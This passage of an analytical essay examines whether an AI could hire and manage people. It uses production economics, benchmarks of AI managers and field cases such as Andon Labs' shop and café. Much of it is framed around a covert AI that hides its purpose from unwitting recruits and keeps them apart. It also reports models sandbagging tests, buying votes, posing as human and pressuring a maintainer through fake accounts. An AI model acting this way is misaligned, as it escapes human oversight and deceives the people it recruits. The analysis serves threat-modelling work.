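*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models production with the same multiplication as the earlier server-room example. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and was destroyed because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned. Kremer defines a worker's skill as the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's step. For example, a worker who does the step perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise has a skill of 95%. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent and that adding workers cannot make up for low skill, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

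The table extends the server-room calculation to a project of 200 steps. As before, the steps are independent, workers succeed 95% of the time, and they retry once after each failure the manager catches.

| Failures the manager catches | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| Half | 59% | 0.5% |
| Nine in ten | 86% | 23% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 94% | 55% |

The workers are the same throughout, so all the improvement down each column comes from monitoring. To reach 86% on the short project without any checks, the AI would need workers who fail about once in 138 attempts instead of once in 20.

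Extra attempts are of limited help on the long project because they can't fix faults that nobody noticed. If a manager catches nine failures in ten, allowing unlimited repeats of each step raises the chance of success only from 23% to 35%. If the manager catches 99 in 100, the chance with unlimited repeats is 90%. An AI that comfortably manages a twenty-step project could therefore fail at one ten times as long, even with equally good recruits, unless it also became much better at finding faults.

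Real failures often come in clusters. If one mislabelled drawing spoils six steps, the failures fall in fewer projects, so a flawless run is more likely than the first row suggests. But second attempts then help less, because the workers will follow the same drawing again.

Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item before anyone wastes more work on it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. In this version, the best workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. An AI with one excellent technician and several average ones would need to know at which step of its project a mistake would do the most damage.

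Skilled workers are also worth most to firms whose other workers are skilled, since a skilled engineer adds little to a project that a colleague's mistakes will ruin. Kremer built on earlier models by Robert Lucas, Sherwin Rosen and others in which the manager's skill multiplies the output of the people below. If management works that way, hiring better recruits does not make up for a bad manager, because a bad manager wastes their talent too. This is about as close as the economic literature comes to the strict relocation claim. But the multiplying effect is an assumption of those models, and a business with a weak manager and a strong foreman can do well.

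An AI could also hire an inspector or commissioning engineer to check the work, which might move a project from the second row of the table to the third. The AI would then have to choose that person and make sure that the contractor was not bribing them.

### Competence for sale

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled the firm as a way of economizing on expertise. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of specialists, who pass the hardest cases further up. If 10,000 workers each meet two problems a day and solve 95% of them, a thousand problems a day go up to the specialists. Fifty specialists can deal with these at twenty a day each, and if they also solve 95%, three people at the top can handle the rest.

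Supervision takes far more people. With ten workers per supervisor and ten supervisors per higher supervisor, 10,000 workers need

1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111

supervisors in four layers. The difference arises because a specialist waits to be asked, while a supervisor has to look at everyone's work. An organization needs both, because a worker who is stuck may phone for help, but one who is cutting corners will not.

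Garicano's hierarchy favors the removal claim because most of the knowledge is at the bottom and arrives with the workers. The upper layers can be outside the employer's organization. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, show that markets for consulting and referrals can produce the same assignment of people and the same earnings as firms. When the electrician is stuck, the AI could pay an electrical engineer for an hour without being able to solve the problem itself.

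Firms also sell several kinds of competence together. A contractor who fits out server rooms provides an electrician, a foreman who knows that electrician's habits, and an office that orders the network line ten weeks ahead. Coase thought that a buyer who took over a supplier's work would probably organize it at greater cost than the supplier did, which is a reason to keep buying from the supplier.

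Bundles also reduce the number of separate results that must all be sound. If four contractors each take five of the server room's twenty steps and each delivers a sound result 95% of the time, all four succeed about 81% of the time. That is almost as high as the success rate with an AI that supervises all twenty steps and catches nine faults in ten. This is a strong argument for removal wherever such contractors exist and their four pieces fit together.

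### When the principal is software

Coase expected inventions like the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to organize people at a distance. In a footnote he added that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets even more. AI could have either effect, because it can draft contracts as easily as it can draw up work schedules. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether an AI would do better by employing people or by buying services on the market.

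The assumption that managers are scarce changes most clearly. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) reviews why organizations become less efficient as they grow. One reason is that some resources, including good managers, cannot be replicated. A good AI manager could be copied as long as there were computers to run the copies. The 1,111 supervisors, who would otherwise be a tenth of the workforce, might then cost little more than electricity and chips.

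Copies could also lose less information. In a human hierarchy of four layers, a worker's complaint goes through three supervisors before it reaches the top. If each passes on 90% of what matters, 73% arrives. Copies with a shared log could avoid most of this loss. But they would still have to agree on who does what, and 1,111 supervisors form 616,605 possible pairs. Xian and colleagues list the growth of these communication pathways as another reason large organizations slow down, and software does not eliminate that growth.

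Human supervisors are also workers, so the principal has to give them a reason to make an effort. Cheng and colleagues assume that an AI always makes the effort. Their AI works on a team managed by a person, so their results apply to an AI manager only by analogy, but the same assumption would remove the need for 1,111 more bonuses. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for now. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also states that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But it cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests, so an AI manager might have some reason to check its own supervisors.

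The model by Cheng and colleagues also shows a cost of keeping recruits apart. Their workers act in sequence, and each sees whether the previous one made an effort. With the right bonuses, a worker who sees the previous one slack off will slack off too. Slacking therefore does more damage to the project and to the slacker's own chance of a bonus, so the principal can offer smaller bonuses. Suppose there are three workers, effort costs each of them $50, and the project succeeds with probability 0.9 if all three make the effort, 0.4 if two do, 0.2 if one does and 0.1 if none does. Workers who cannot see one another each need a bonus of $100, or $300 in total. In the chain, the bonuses are $62.50, about $71 and $100, or about $234 in total. A secretive AI that keeps its recruits from seeing one another's work has to pay the higher amount.

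An AI manager is likely to have plenty of attention for supervising people but too little evidence that it can trust. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by how easily the person delegating can verify the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, but work that is hard to verify calls for either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Much of the work an AI would need people for is physical, and the AI cannot inspect it directly. A thousand copies of the AI can study a photograph of a fire alarm, and none of them will discover that it was taken in a different building. In the pay example, extra copies could raise the judge's accuracy above 75% only if the evidence from the site were good enough.

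Tomašev and colleagues also classify tasks by how much background they require. Tasks that need little background can go to less trusted workers, which suits an AI that needs to hide information. But the AI still has to judge what those workers can do, and current models tend to be overconfident.

Rank can make this worse. The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where a large gap in experience or authority can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. The senior person may also leave things out, assuming that the junior one knows more than they do. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar failures when an AI delegates. An electrician who would argue with an ordinary client about a damp wall may keep quiet if the client is a machine that has been right about everything else. The AI could then lose some of the corrections that make recruits more useful than robot arms.

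People who accept an authority have what organization theorists call a zone of indifference, a range of instructions that they follow without much thought. A covert AI would benefit from a wide zone, because recruits wouldn't ask why they were delivering servers to a disused dairy. But those recruits may also fail to question mistakes in their instructions, such as the wrong voltage for the servers.

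## Controlled tests of AI models as managers

To compare managers fairly, an experimenter has to give them the same workers and the same job. That is expensive with people, so most experiments on AI managers use AI workers or simulated people. These experiments can show how well a model plans, delegates and checks work, but not how it handles workers who steal equipment.

### Planning and delegating

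*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) introduced Manager Agent Gym, a simulator in which an AI runs a project. The manager starts with a chart showing which tasks have to wait for others. It can split tasks, assign them to AI workers or simulated people, inspect the results and send messages. The researchers ran 20 projects, including an airline launch and a contract negotiation, five times each.

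They tried three managers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One picked its actions at random, as a baseline. Another reasoned at every turn about what to do next. The third gave each task to the most suitable worker at the start and then left everybody alone. On average they scored as follows:

| Manager | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
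| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The step-by-step manager was also slow, averaging 46.9 hours per project, largely because later tasks had to wait for the simulated people. Assigning everything at the start cut the time sharply on 16 of the 20 projects, including by 83 hours on a marketing campaign. No manager did well on goal completion, constraints and run time together. The manager that achieved the most broke more of the constraints, and the one that kept to them took far longer.

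A manager did better once it stopped managing, which counts somewhat against the relocation claim. Further intervention can evidently do harm when the workers are competent and the plan is sensible. But the simulator supplied most of the plan, whereas an AI fitting out a server room would have to find out for itself that the network line takes ten weeks. The simulator also ended each run after 100 management actions, which may have disadvantaged a manager that used them up one at a time.

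Better models manage differently. The older GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and requests for updates. GPT-5 split tasks 14 times as often, recorded 26 times as many dependencies between them, and reached more of its goals.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different benchmark, where the manager has to create its own team. Twelve models took turns as manager, always with the same AI models as workers. The manager could read only text and only some of the files, so it had to delegate anything involving pictures, sound or video. A program checked the answers to 258 questions across 41 scenarios in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Claude Fable 5 got 74% of them right, GPT-5.5 got 64%, and the weakest manager, GLM-4.7-Flash, got 34%.

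Google's Gemma 4, which provided most of the workers, scored 57% as manager. Replacing it with a much stronger manager while keeping the same workers added about 18 percentage points, a substantial gain. However, eleven of the twelve managers scored between 57% and 74%, so even a mediocre manager seems to do fairly well with good workers. The scores don't measure delegation alone, because the manager also combines the workers' findings into the final answer, and a stronger model would probably do that better even if it delegated no better.

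All twelve models were careless about file access. Even under the best manager, workers on average opened fewer than half of the files they had permission to see. An AI with a secret to keep would have to be much stricter, but these models had none, and sharing a whole folder is quicker than choosing files from it.

A model can also be good at a task but bad at delegating it. *DynaFlow* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B answering questions directly with the same model delegating them to workers that also ran on Qwen3.5-27B. Delegating lowered accuracy on five of six benchmarks. After the researchers trained only the manager, it did at least as well by delegating as the original model had done alone on all six. In the terms used earlier, *M*, the competence that managing takes, was larger than *S*, the competence that the workers supplied, until the manager was trained. Companies that sell teams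 of AI agents have a strong incentive to pay for such training, so a model that persuades well but delegates badly may soon get better at delegating.

Adding workers can hurt a team when nobody coordinates them. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions with teams of AI agents and simulated people, and found that an additional collaborator could lower a team's performance. Combining a shared memory with a rule that a designated member had to approve certain actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three.

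### Sending work back

Rejecting bad work should improve it, as long as the manager can recognize bad work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested this in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, using market reports about 43 gaming laptops. Two teams of AI agents each wrote a report on every laptop. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. One team's manager could reject a colleague's work and demand a revision, up to twice per report, while the other team's manager could only comment.

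A panel of five AI judges rated the reports slightly worse when the manager could reject work. Usefulness averaged 4.62 out of 5, against 4.72 when the manager could not, and clarity was also lower. Two human readers compared 20 pairs of the reports and favored the manager without that power in 21 of the 39 choices where they had a preference, which is close to chance. Managers who could reject work also used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

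The drafts show that the problem arose during revision. Before any intervention, the writer's first draft was about as confident and as long as the report from the other team. When told to revise, the writer usually kept most of the text and added qualifications. The finished reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

Agachan and colleagues conclude that letting a manager send work back helps when the manager can verify something and does harm when the manager can only offer an opinion. Their experiment supports the claim of harm better than the claim of benefit. The laptops' specifications were the only part that anyone could check, and 85 of the 86 reports had them right, so a manager who checked them had almost nothing to correct. The evidence of benefit comes mostly from other experiments, whose tasks had definite answers. For example, the AI manager in *AOrchestra*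 (2026) created its own workers and scored 80% on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, beating every other system in the comparison. But that result does not separate the effect of sending work back from the effect of delegation as a whole.

The distinction matters for physical work. If an AI rejects an electrician's work because a sensor shows the wrong voltage, the electrician knows what to fix, but an AI that rejects a written report for sounding unconvincing will probably get a longer report. Unlike these writers, who complied, a person might also argue or stop answering.

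*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave its AI workers a reason to slack, which the AI writers did not have. In each round, five players received 20 tokens each and could contribute any number to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back 0.32 of each token contributed, so contributing nothing left that player 13.6 tokens better off than contributing all 20. In some versions one player was the manager, who saw every contribution and could spend up to ten tokens a round on fines. Each token spent took three from the fined player. Spending five tokens therefore imposed a fine of 15, enough to wipe out the gain from contributing nothing, so the manager could deter two free-riders a round.

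Grok 3 contributed in 16% of its turns without a manager and in all of them with one. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of its turns, though it often paid less than it had promised. Seyedin and colleagues attribute these increases to the manager's power to enforce. But the groups with managers could also send messages, while the groups they were compared with could not. Messages alone had raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so the manager's own effect was much smaller than the full increase.

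Good workers weren't always good managers. GPT-4o contributed almost every time but was not among the strongest elected managers, while groups managed by Grok did well. When the manager's post came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes. This gives an AI another reason to check its own supervisors.

### People who answer to an AI

Experiments with human workers are rarer, and their results favor the AI more than many people would expect. Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati (2026), in *Generative AI Agents and Coordination at Work*, ran a preregistered experiment, with predictions and methods fixed beforehand. According to Agachan and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, an AI manager raised the performance of human teams through communication alone. An AI working remotely would also rely on communication, so this is some evidence that it could coordinate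 recruits, though not that it would match a good human manager.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes a 2024 field experiment by Dong and colleagues that directly compared AI and human managers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers under AI managers and under human ones did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue. People surveyed for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, but this disapproval did not translate into worse work. Mechanical Turk workers are used to doing short jobs for strangers they never meet, so the result is weak evidence about managing a technician who has to stay for a year, though it is good evidence about errands.

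Some evidence suggests that people would mind an AI manager more in a longer relationship. In five preregistered studies cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Jago and colleagues found that people felt they had lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager. Other researchers found that people rate the same supportive message as less empathetic when it is labeled as written by an AI. Both effects depend on what the worker believes, so an AI that passed for a human manager might avoid them until someone asked to meet in person.

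Workplace accounts describe a problem that a short experiment could miss. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers described presuming that an AI manager's decisions were correct. They also talked less with human managers and colleagues, so they had fewer chances to raise concerns or learn how things were done. Mistakes can then go uncorrected, as they can under a steep authority gradient. For example, a cooling engineer who would have mentioned a small leak to the boss over coffee may not open a support ticket about it.

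*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tests how well people lead human and AI followers, so it is not evidence that AI leads people well. The researchers asked 249 people to lead teams of three followers in solving puzzles, such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Each follower held some of the clues, and the leader had to collect them by asking questions and then decide on an answer. Each leader worked through six puzzles with human followers and another six with AI followers. Leaders who did well with one kind of follower usually did well with the other. The correlation was 0.81 after correction for measurement error, and 0.69 after the researchers also allowed for the leaders' individual skills, such as intelligence and typing speed.

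All the leaders in the experiment were human, however. The results support using AI followers to identify good human leaders, but they don't show whether an AI can lead people well. Testing that would require putting an AI in charge of people.

The same experiment does bear on the removal claim. Leaders one standard deviation above the average solved 53% of the puzzles, and those one standard deviation below it solved 10%. Every team had enough information to find the answer, so the weaker leaders were failing to get that information from their followers. This counts against the idea that competent recruits make up for an incompetent manager, at least where all the information has to pass through one person. In most workplaces the followers would talk to each other and might find the fault without the leader. An AI that keeps its recruits apart for secrecy gives up that advantage and, like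 these leaders, has to gather all the information itself.

Weidmann and colleagues also found that leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers, but this made no reliable difference with AI followers. The model that manages AI workers best may therefore lack something that human workers respond to. Short puzzles also don't test whether a leader can keep a team working together for months. The longer trials with real staff are mostly demonstrations, such as AI-run shops and events, with no second manager for comparison.

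### Checking photographs and finishing projects

An AI that manages people remotely has to judge much of their work from pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested AI models on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, and found consistent weaknesses. The questions range from reading text to visual tracking, and the researchers designed them so that a model could not answer from general knowledge without looking at the picture.

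Small error rates compound here, as they do over the steps of a project. A manager that judges each photograph correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, judges a set of twenty without a mistake only about 54% of the time. Mistakes would be easier to catch if the AI made them inconsistently. Two different answers about the same fire alarm would be a reason to ask for another photograph, but repeating the question wouldn't reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time.

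The benchmark measures whether a model can identify what is in a picture, but it doesn't test how the model would deal with a contractor who had sent a misleading picture.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures whether an AI can finish a whole project alone. It consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

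An AI that scored well on the index would need fewer people, because it could, for example, draw the floor plan of the server room itself instead of hiring somebody to do it. But its score would be much weaker evidence of how well it could manage the people it still needed. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, so a model could score 100% without having to follow up on a late delivery. Each project also comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, which few managers get.

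In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had to use human evaluators because automated systems could not yet judge such varied work reliably. This is more relevant to management than the scores are, because an AI that commissions work from freelancers has to make the same judgment before it pays them.

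## AI systems that have hired and directed people

Since 2025, a few AI systems have recruited people for real work involving landlords, wages and customers. None of these cases included a matching business run by a human manager for comparison, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But they include many practical problems that are absent from laboratory studies, such as workers arriving late and deliveries to a locked door. Observers can also see who stepped in when the AI made a mistake.

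Most of the detail comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run and publishes the results. The company has a commercial reason to seek attention, because it began offering its software to other organizations in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But reporters have visited both of its larger businesses and found much the same problems the company describes.

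An earlier experiment, Project Vend, put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away its entire stock. A second phase of Project Vend added a better model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found the AI worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. The better tools fixed much of the bookkeeping, but an AI that has to pick an honest contractor needs good judgment about people more than it needs good bookkeeping.

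### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an AI agent named Luna a company card, internet access and $100,000, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. SFist (2026) reported that month that the founders did not expect it to make much money.

Luna handled most of the planning without trouble. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them jobs after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project because they had no retail experience, which is a sensible reason to reject someone for a shop assistant's job.

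Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the job listing would confuse people and put off good candidates. So even an AI with nothing to hide found it convenient to leave recruits partly uninformed. This probably did not harm the work, since recruits could stack books without knowing that an AI had interviewed them.

Luna's first problems were logistical. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on sale. It also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

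The shop also had trouble taking payment. In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Customers normally pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. An employee was in the shop but could not take cash, a card or a payment app because nobody had given the staff permission. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent payment links that didn't work and sometimes did not reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

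Any shop assistant can sell a mug, but *S*, the competence that recruits supply, includes only what they are allowed to do. Here the AI, or whoever designed the checkout, had let only the AI make sales, even though it was the one member of the team that could go offline.

### The employee who was late

Luna's best-known failure was its handling of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The staff handbook Luna had written required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. An employee late that often would reach the third late arrival by about the fourth shift. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and Luna kept forgiving the lateness. According to The Next Web, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but for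 months it took no action affecting the person's contract.

The shop stayed closed for hours as a result. The employee also tested other limits, according to the company's own description, which Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. When the employee later announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

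Unlike the principal in economists' models of moral hazard, Luna could see whether its workers made an effort, but it attached no consequences to what it saw. If a manager forgives all lateness, noticing it gives workers no additional reason to be punctual.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether this person was right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal. According to Pirate Wires (2026), people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation, and Luna had suggested that a human have the conversation. Luna then moved too quickly to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had already missed an interview.

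Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Andon Labs also replayed the situation with other models, and the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. This is mildly reassuring about the advanced models' judgment, but the decision was easy given 17 late arrivals and a written policy. The replays are much weaker evidence of whether a stronger model would have remembered during routine work that the policy existed.

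It is unclear which model was responsible. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the store opened. In August The Next Web still named that model, while The Star named the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Either Andon Labs had changed models by then or one of the outlets is wrong.

### What Andon Labs did for its AI

According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs legally employs everyone at the store and gives them guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Luna therefore doesn't have to overcome the doubts about payment that recruits would have about an anonymous client.

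The company also supplies much of Luna's administrative support. Luna told Sherwood News that it uses outside services for payments, checkout and personnel, and databases that Andon Labs maintains. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the AI's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Luna takes broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts to "the Board". A hired shop manager works in roughly the same way, but this arrangement lets Luna pass on the problems it finds hardest, which would tell us most about its competence.

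The Next Web goes further in claiming that every consequential decision has followed a human prompt. That seems too harsh, because Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, and both decisions had consequences, some of them bad.

By September 2026, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to an SFGate report quoted on Slashdot. The store's revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The stock resembled the children's section of a museum gift shop. The clerk was not allowed to sell him a soda called Olipop, so he had to ask Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the store did not sell lollipops.

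The staff seem happy enough, as Schäfer also reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the store was not making money. The clerk Felix Carson described Luna to IEEE Spectrum as a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off. Such goodwill would help an AI that needs to keep a technician for a year, although some of it may come from Luna's tolerance of so much lateness.

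Carson also said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors while he and his colleagues do the physical work. According to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted on Slashdot, he does not always obey when Luna sends him to the back of the store, because that would leave nobody watching the front. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up, though he knows from being in the store that it is screwed down.

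### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent named Mona in charge. Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, sent the baristas instructions through Slack.

The preparations went well. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, and obtained permits for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. This is some evidence against the view that local officials would stop a recruited workforce, though permits for café seating are very different from a permit for an arms factory.

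Mona also found hiring easy, and it disclosed in the first line of its job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), about 30 people applied, some with doctorates and some from the technology industry. Mona passed over those applicants and chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. Luna's worry about frightening off good applicants was therefore probably exaggerated, at least for a harmless business that was part of a famous experiment.

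Mona also ordered the café's supplies. In the first week it bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on these orders and on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers. Other deliveries included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

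Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the AI's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an order had dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer tell that it had placed the order. A human manager who forgot an order could still find the gloves by looking in the cupboard.

The baristas corrected Mona's mistakes where they could. They kept the eggs out of the oven and found something to serve when there was no bread. Grzelczak noticed that sandwiches made in advance were going bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead. But the staff learned about a bad order only when it arrived, after the money had been spent. If Mona had asked a barista to approve each order, the barista would probably have stopped the egg order. How much an AI's recruits can correct its mistakes therefore depends partly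 on how it arranges the work, which is a management skill.

Andon Labs later moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how a different model would run the café. Grzelczak described the early Mona as flexible and not pushy, while Nextgov/FCW's reporter called the new version a busybody. It checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The café had no cinnamon buns on the day of the reporter's visit because Mona had not ordered any. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes.

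This comparison of the two models is unfair because the second took over the first one's staff, suppliers and losses, but it suggests that asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean managing better. GPT-5.5 also did respectably in the laboratory when it managed a team of AI workers, though they, unlike human staff, did not need practical things such as a key.

The café's finances are worse than the shop's. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, with much of the spending having gone on one-time setup costs. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of an original 300,000, a loss of about 94%. The café had lost another 715 kronor that morning. If it kept losing at least that much each day, the rest would have run out within 26 days.

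The café was still open in November, when it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, so somebody has presumably added money since June. The token bill is weak evidence against the idea that AI managers are cheap, because with so few sales a human manager's wage would also have used up the revenue.

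Sorted by function, the record of the two businesses looks like this:

| Function | What the AI managed | What failed | Who made up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Brand, menu or stock, prices, permits, staff policy | Choosing things that enough customers wanted | Nobody so far |
| Logistics | Suppliers, utilities, job advertisements | Rotas, repeat orders, delivery times, payments | Staff came in at short notice and changed the menu |
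| Monitoring | Cameras, photographs, questions to staff | Telling a fixture from a coaster | Staff on the spot |
| Error correction | Warnings, training, accepting advice | Applying its own rules; stopping bad orders early | Baristas for the food, Andon Labs for the dismissal |

### Two events by AI Village

An AI with a poor memory might do better at running a one-evening event than a shop, which takes months. AI Village, a public project in which several AI agents work together on a shared goal, has tried holding such an event twice. The first, in June 2025, drew 23 guests. The second, in June 2026, drew only 15 guests from more than 70 sign-ups, so at most about one in five of those who signed up came. The 2026 figures come from an AI-written summary, which is less reliable than a guest list would be.

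An experienced human organizer found the venue for the second event, signed for it and did the shopping. The organizer therefore took over most of the logistics from the AI agents, along with all the legal responsibility for the venue.

This case gives the removal claim some support. The agents did not have to become good at booking rooms, because one capable person was willing to do it, and the event took place. But the organizer knew what the event was for and could act on that knowledge at every step, which an unwitting proxy could not do.

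The fall from 23 guests to 15 is almost no evidence about progress in AI, because there were only two events and attendance depends on the occasion, the date and the publicity as much as on the organizer. The gap between sign-ups and guests is more useful. A message from an AI can get a stranger to click a button, but getting that person to travel across town on a weekday evening is harder. A plan that needs 70 people in one place therefore can't assume that 70 replies will be enough.

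### Errands on RentAHuman

The marketplace RentAHuman shows the same thing on a much larger scale. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 job posts from February 2026, the month the site opened. Clients submitted 99 of them (32.7%) through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a form.

An AI did not necessarily decide to hire somebody in all 99 cases, since a person may have told an AI agent to post the job or written a simple script that did so. Some of the other posts may also have come from AI agents that filled in the form like any other visitor. The share roughly indicates how much of the hiring ran through software, but it does not reliably show whether a person or an AI decided to hire.

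Willing people were easy to find. The posts offered 12,049 places at a median pay of $25 and attracted 50,953 applications, which is more than four per place and about 168 per post. A client who spent two minutes on each application would need more than five and a half hours to read those for one post, though an AI could read them all in moments.

It is much harder to tell how many applicants did any work. The study gives 97.4% as the share of places filled, but its own table shows 295 of 12,049 places filled, which is 2.4%. The higher figure may come from mistakenly dividing 295 by the 303 posts instead of by the number of places.

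Even 2.4% may be wrong, because the site's records are inconsistent. Of the 37 posts with the status "completed", 35 show no filled place. Clients may have chosen and paid workers elsewhere without updating the count, in which case the site did better than it looks, or they may have marked jobs as complete to close them, in which case it did worse.

If the low figure is roughly right, people were seeking work that hardly anyone gave them. Clients who could choose a person, explain the task and accept the result would then be scarce. This fits the relocation claim rather well. Another possibility is that many people posted jobs on a new and much-discussed website to see what would happen, and never meant to hire anyone. February's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and a marketplace's first month is a bad guide to what it will be like at the end of the year.

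Some of the posts sought help with fraud or deception. The lack of management may not matter for these jobs, since each is short and needs only one willing person. Similarly, in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model pressured a software maintainer through fake accounts and needed only one person to act, with no organization behind them.

### Where the work broke down

Recruiting was the easy part in every case. One barista job drew 30 applicants, and errands on RentAHuman drew thousands. The AIs mostly interviewed sensibly and didn't have to trick anyone into accepting a job. This supports the idea that AI can find human proxies before it can manage them well, though only for safe, legal and mostly pleasant work.

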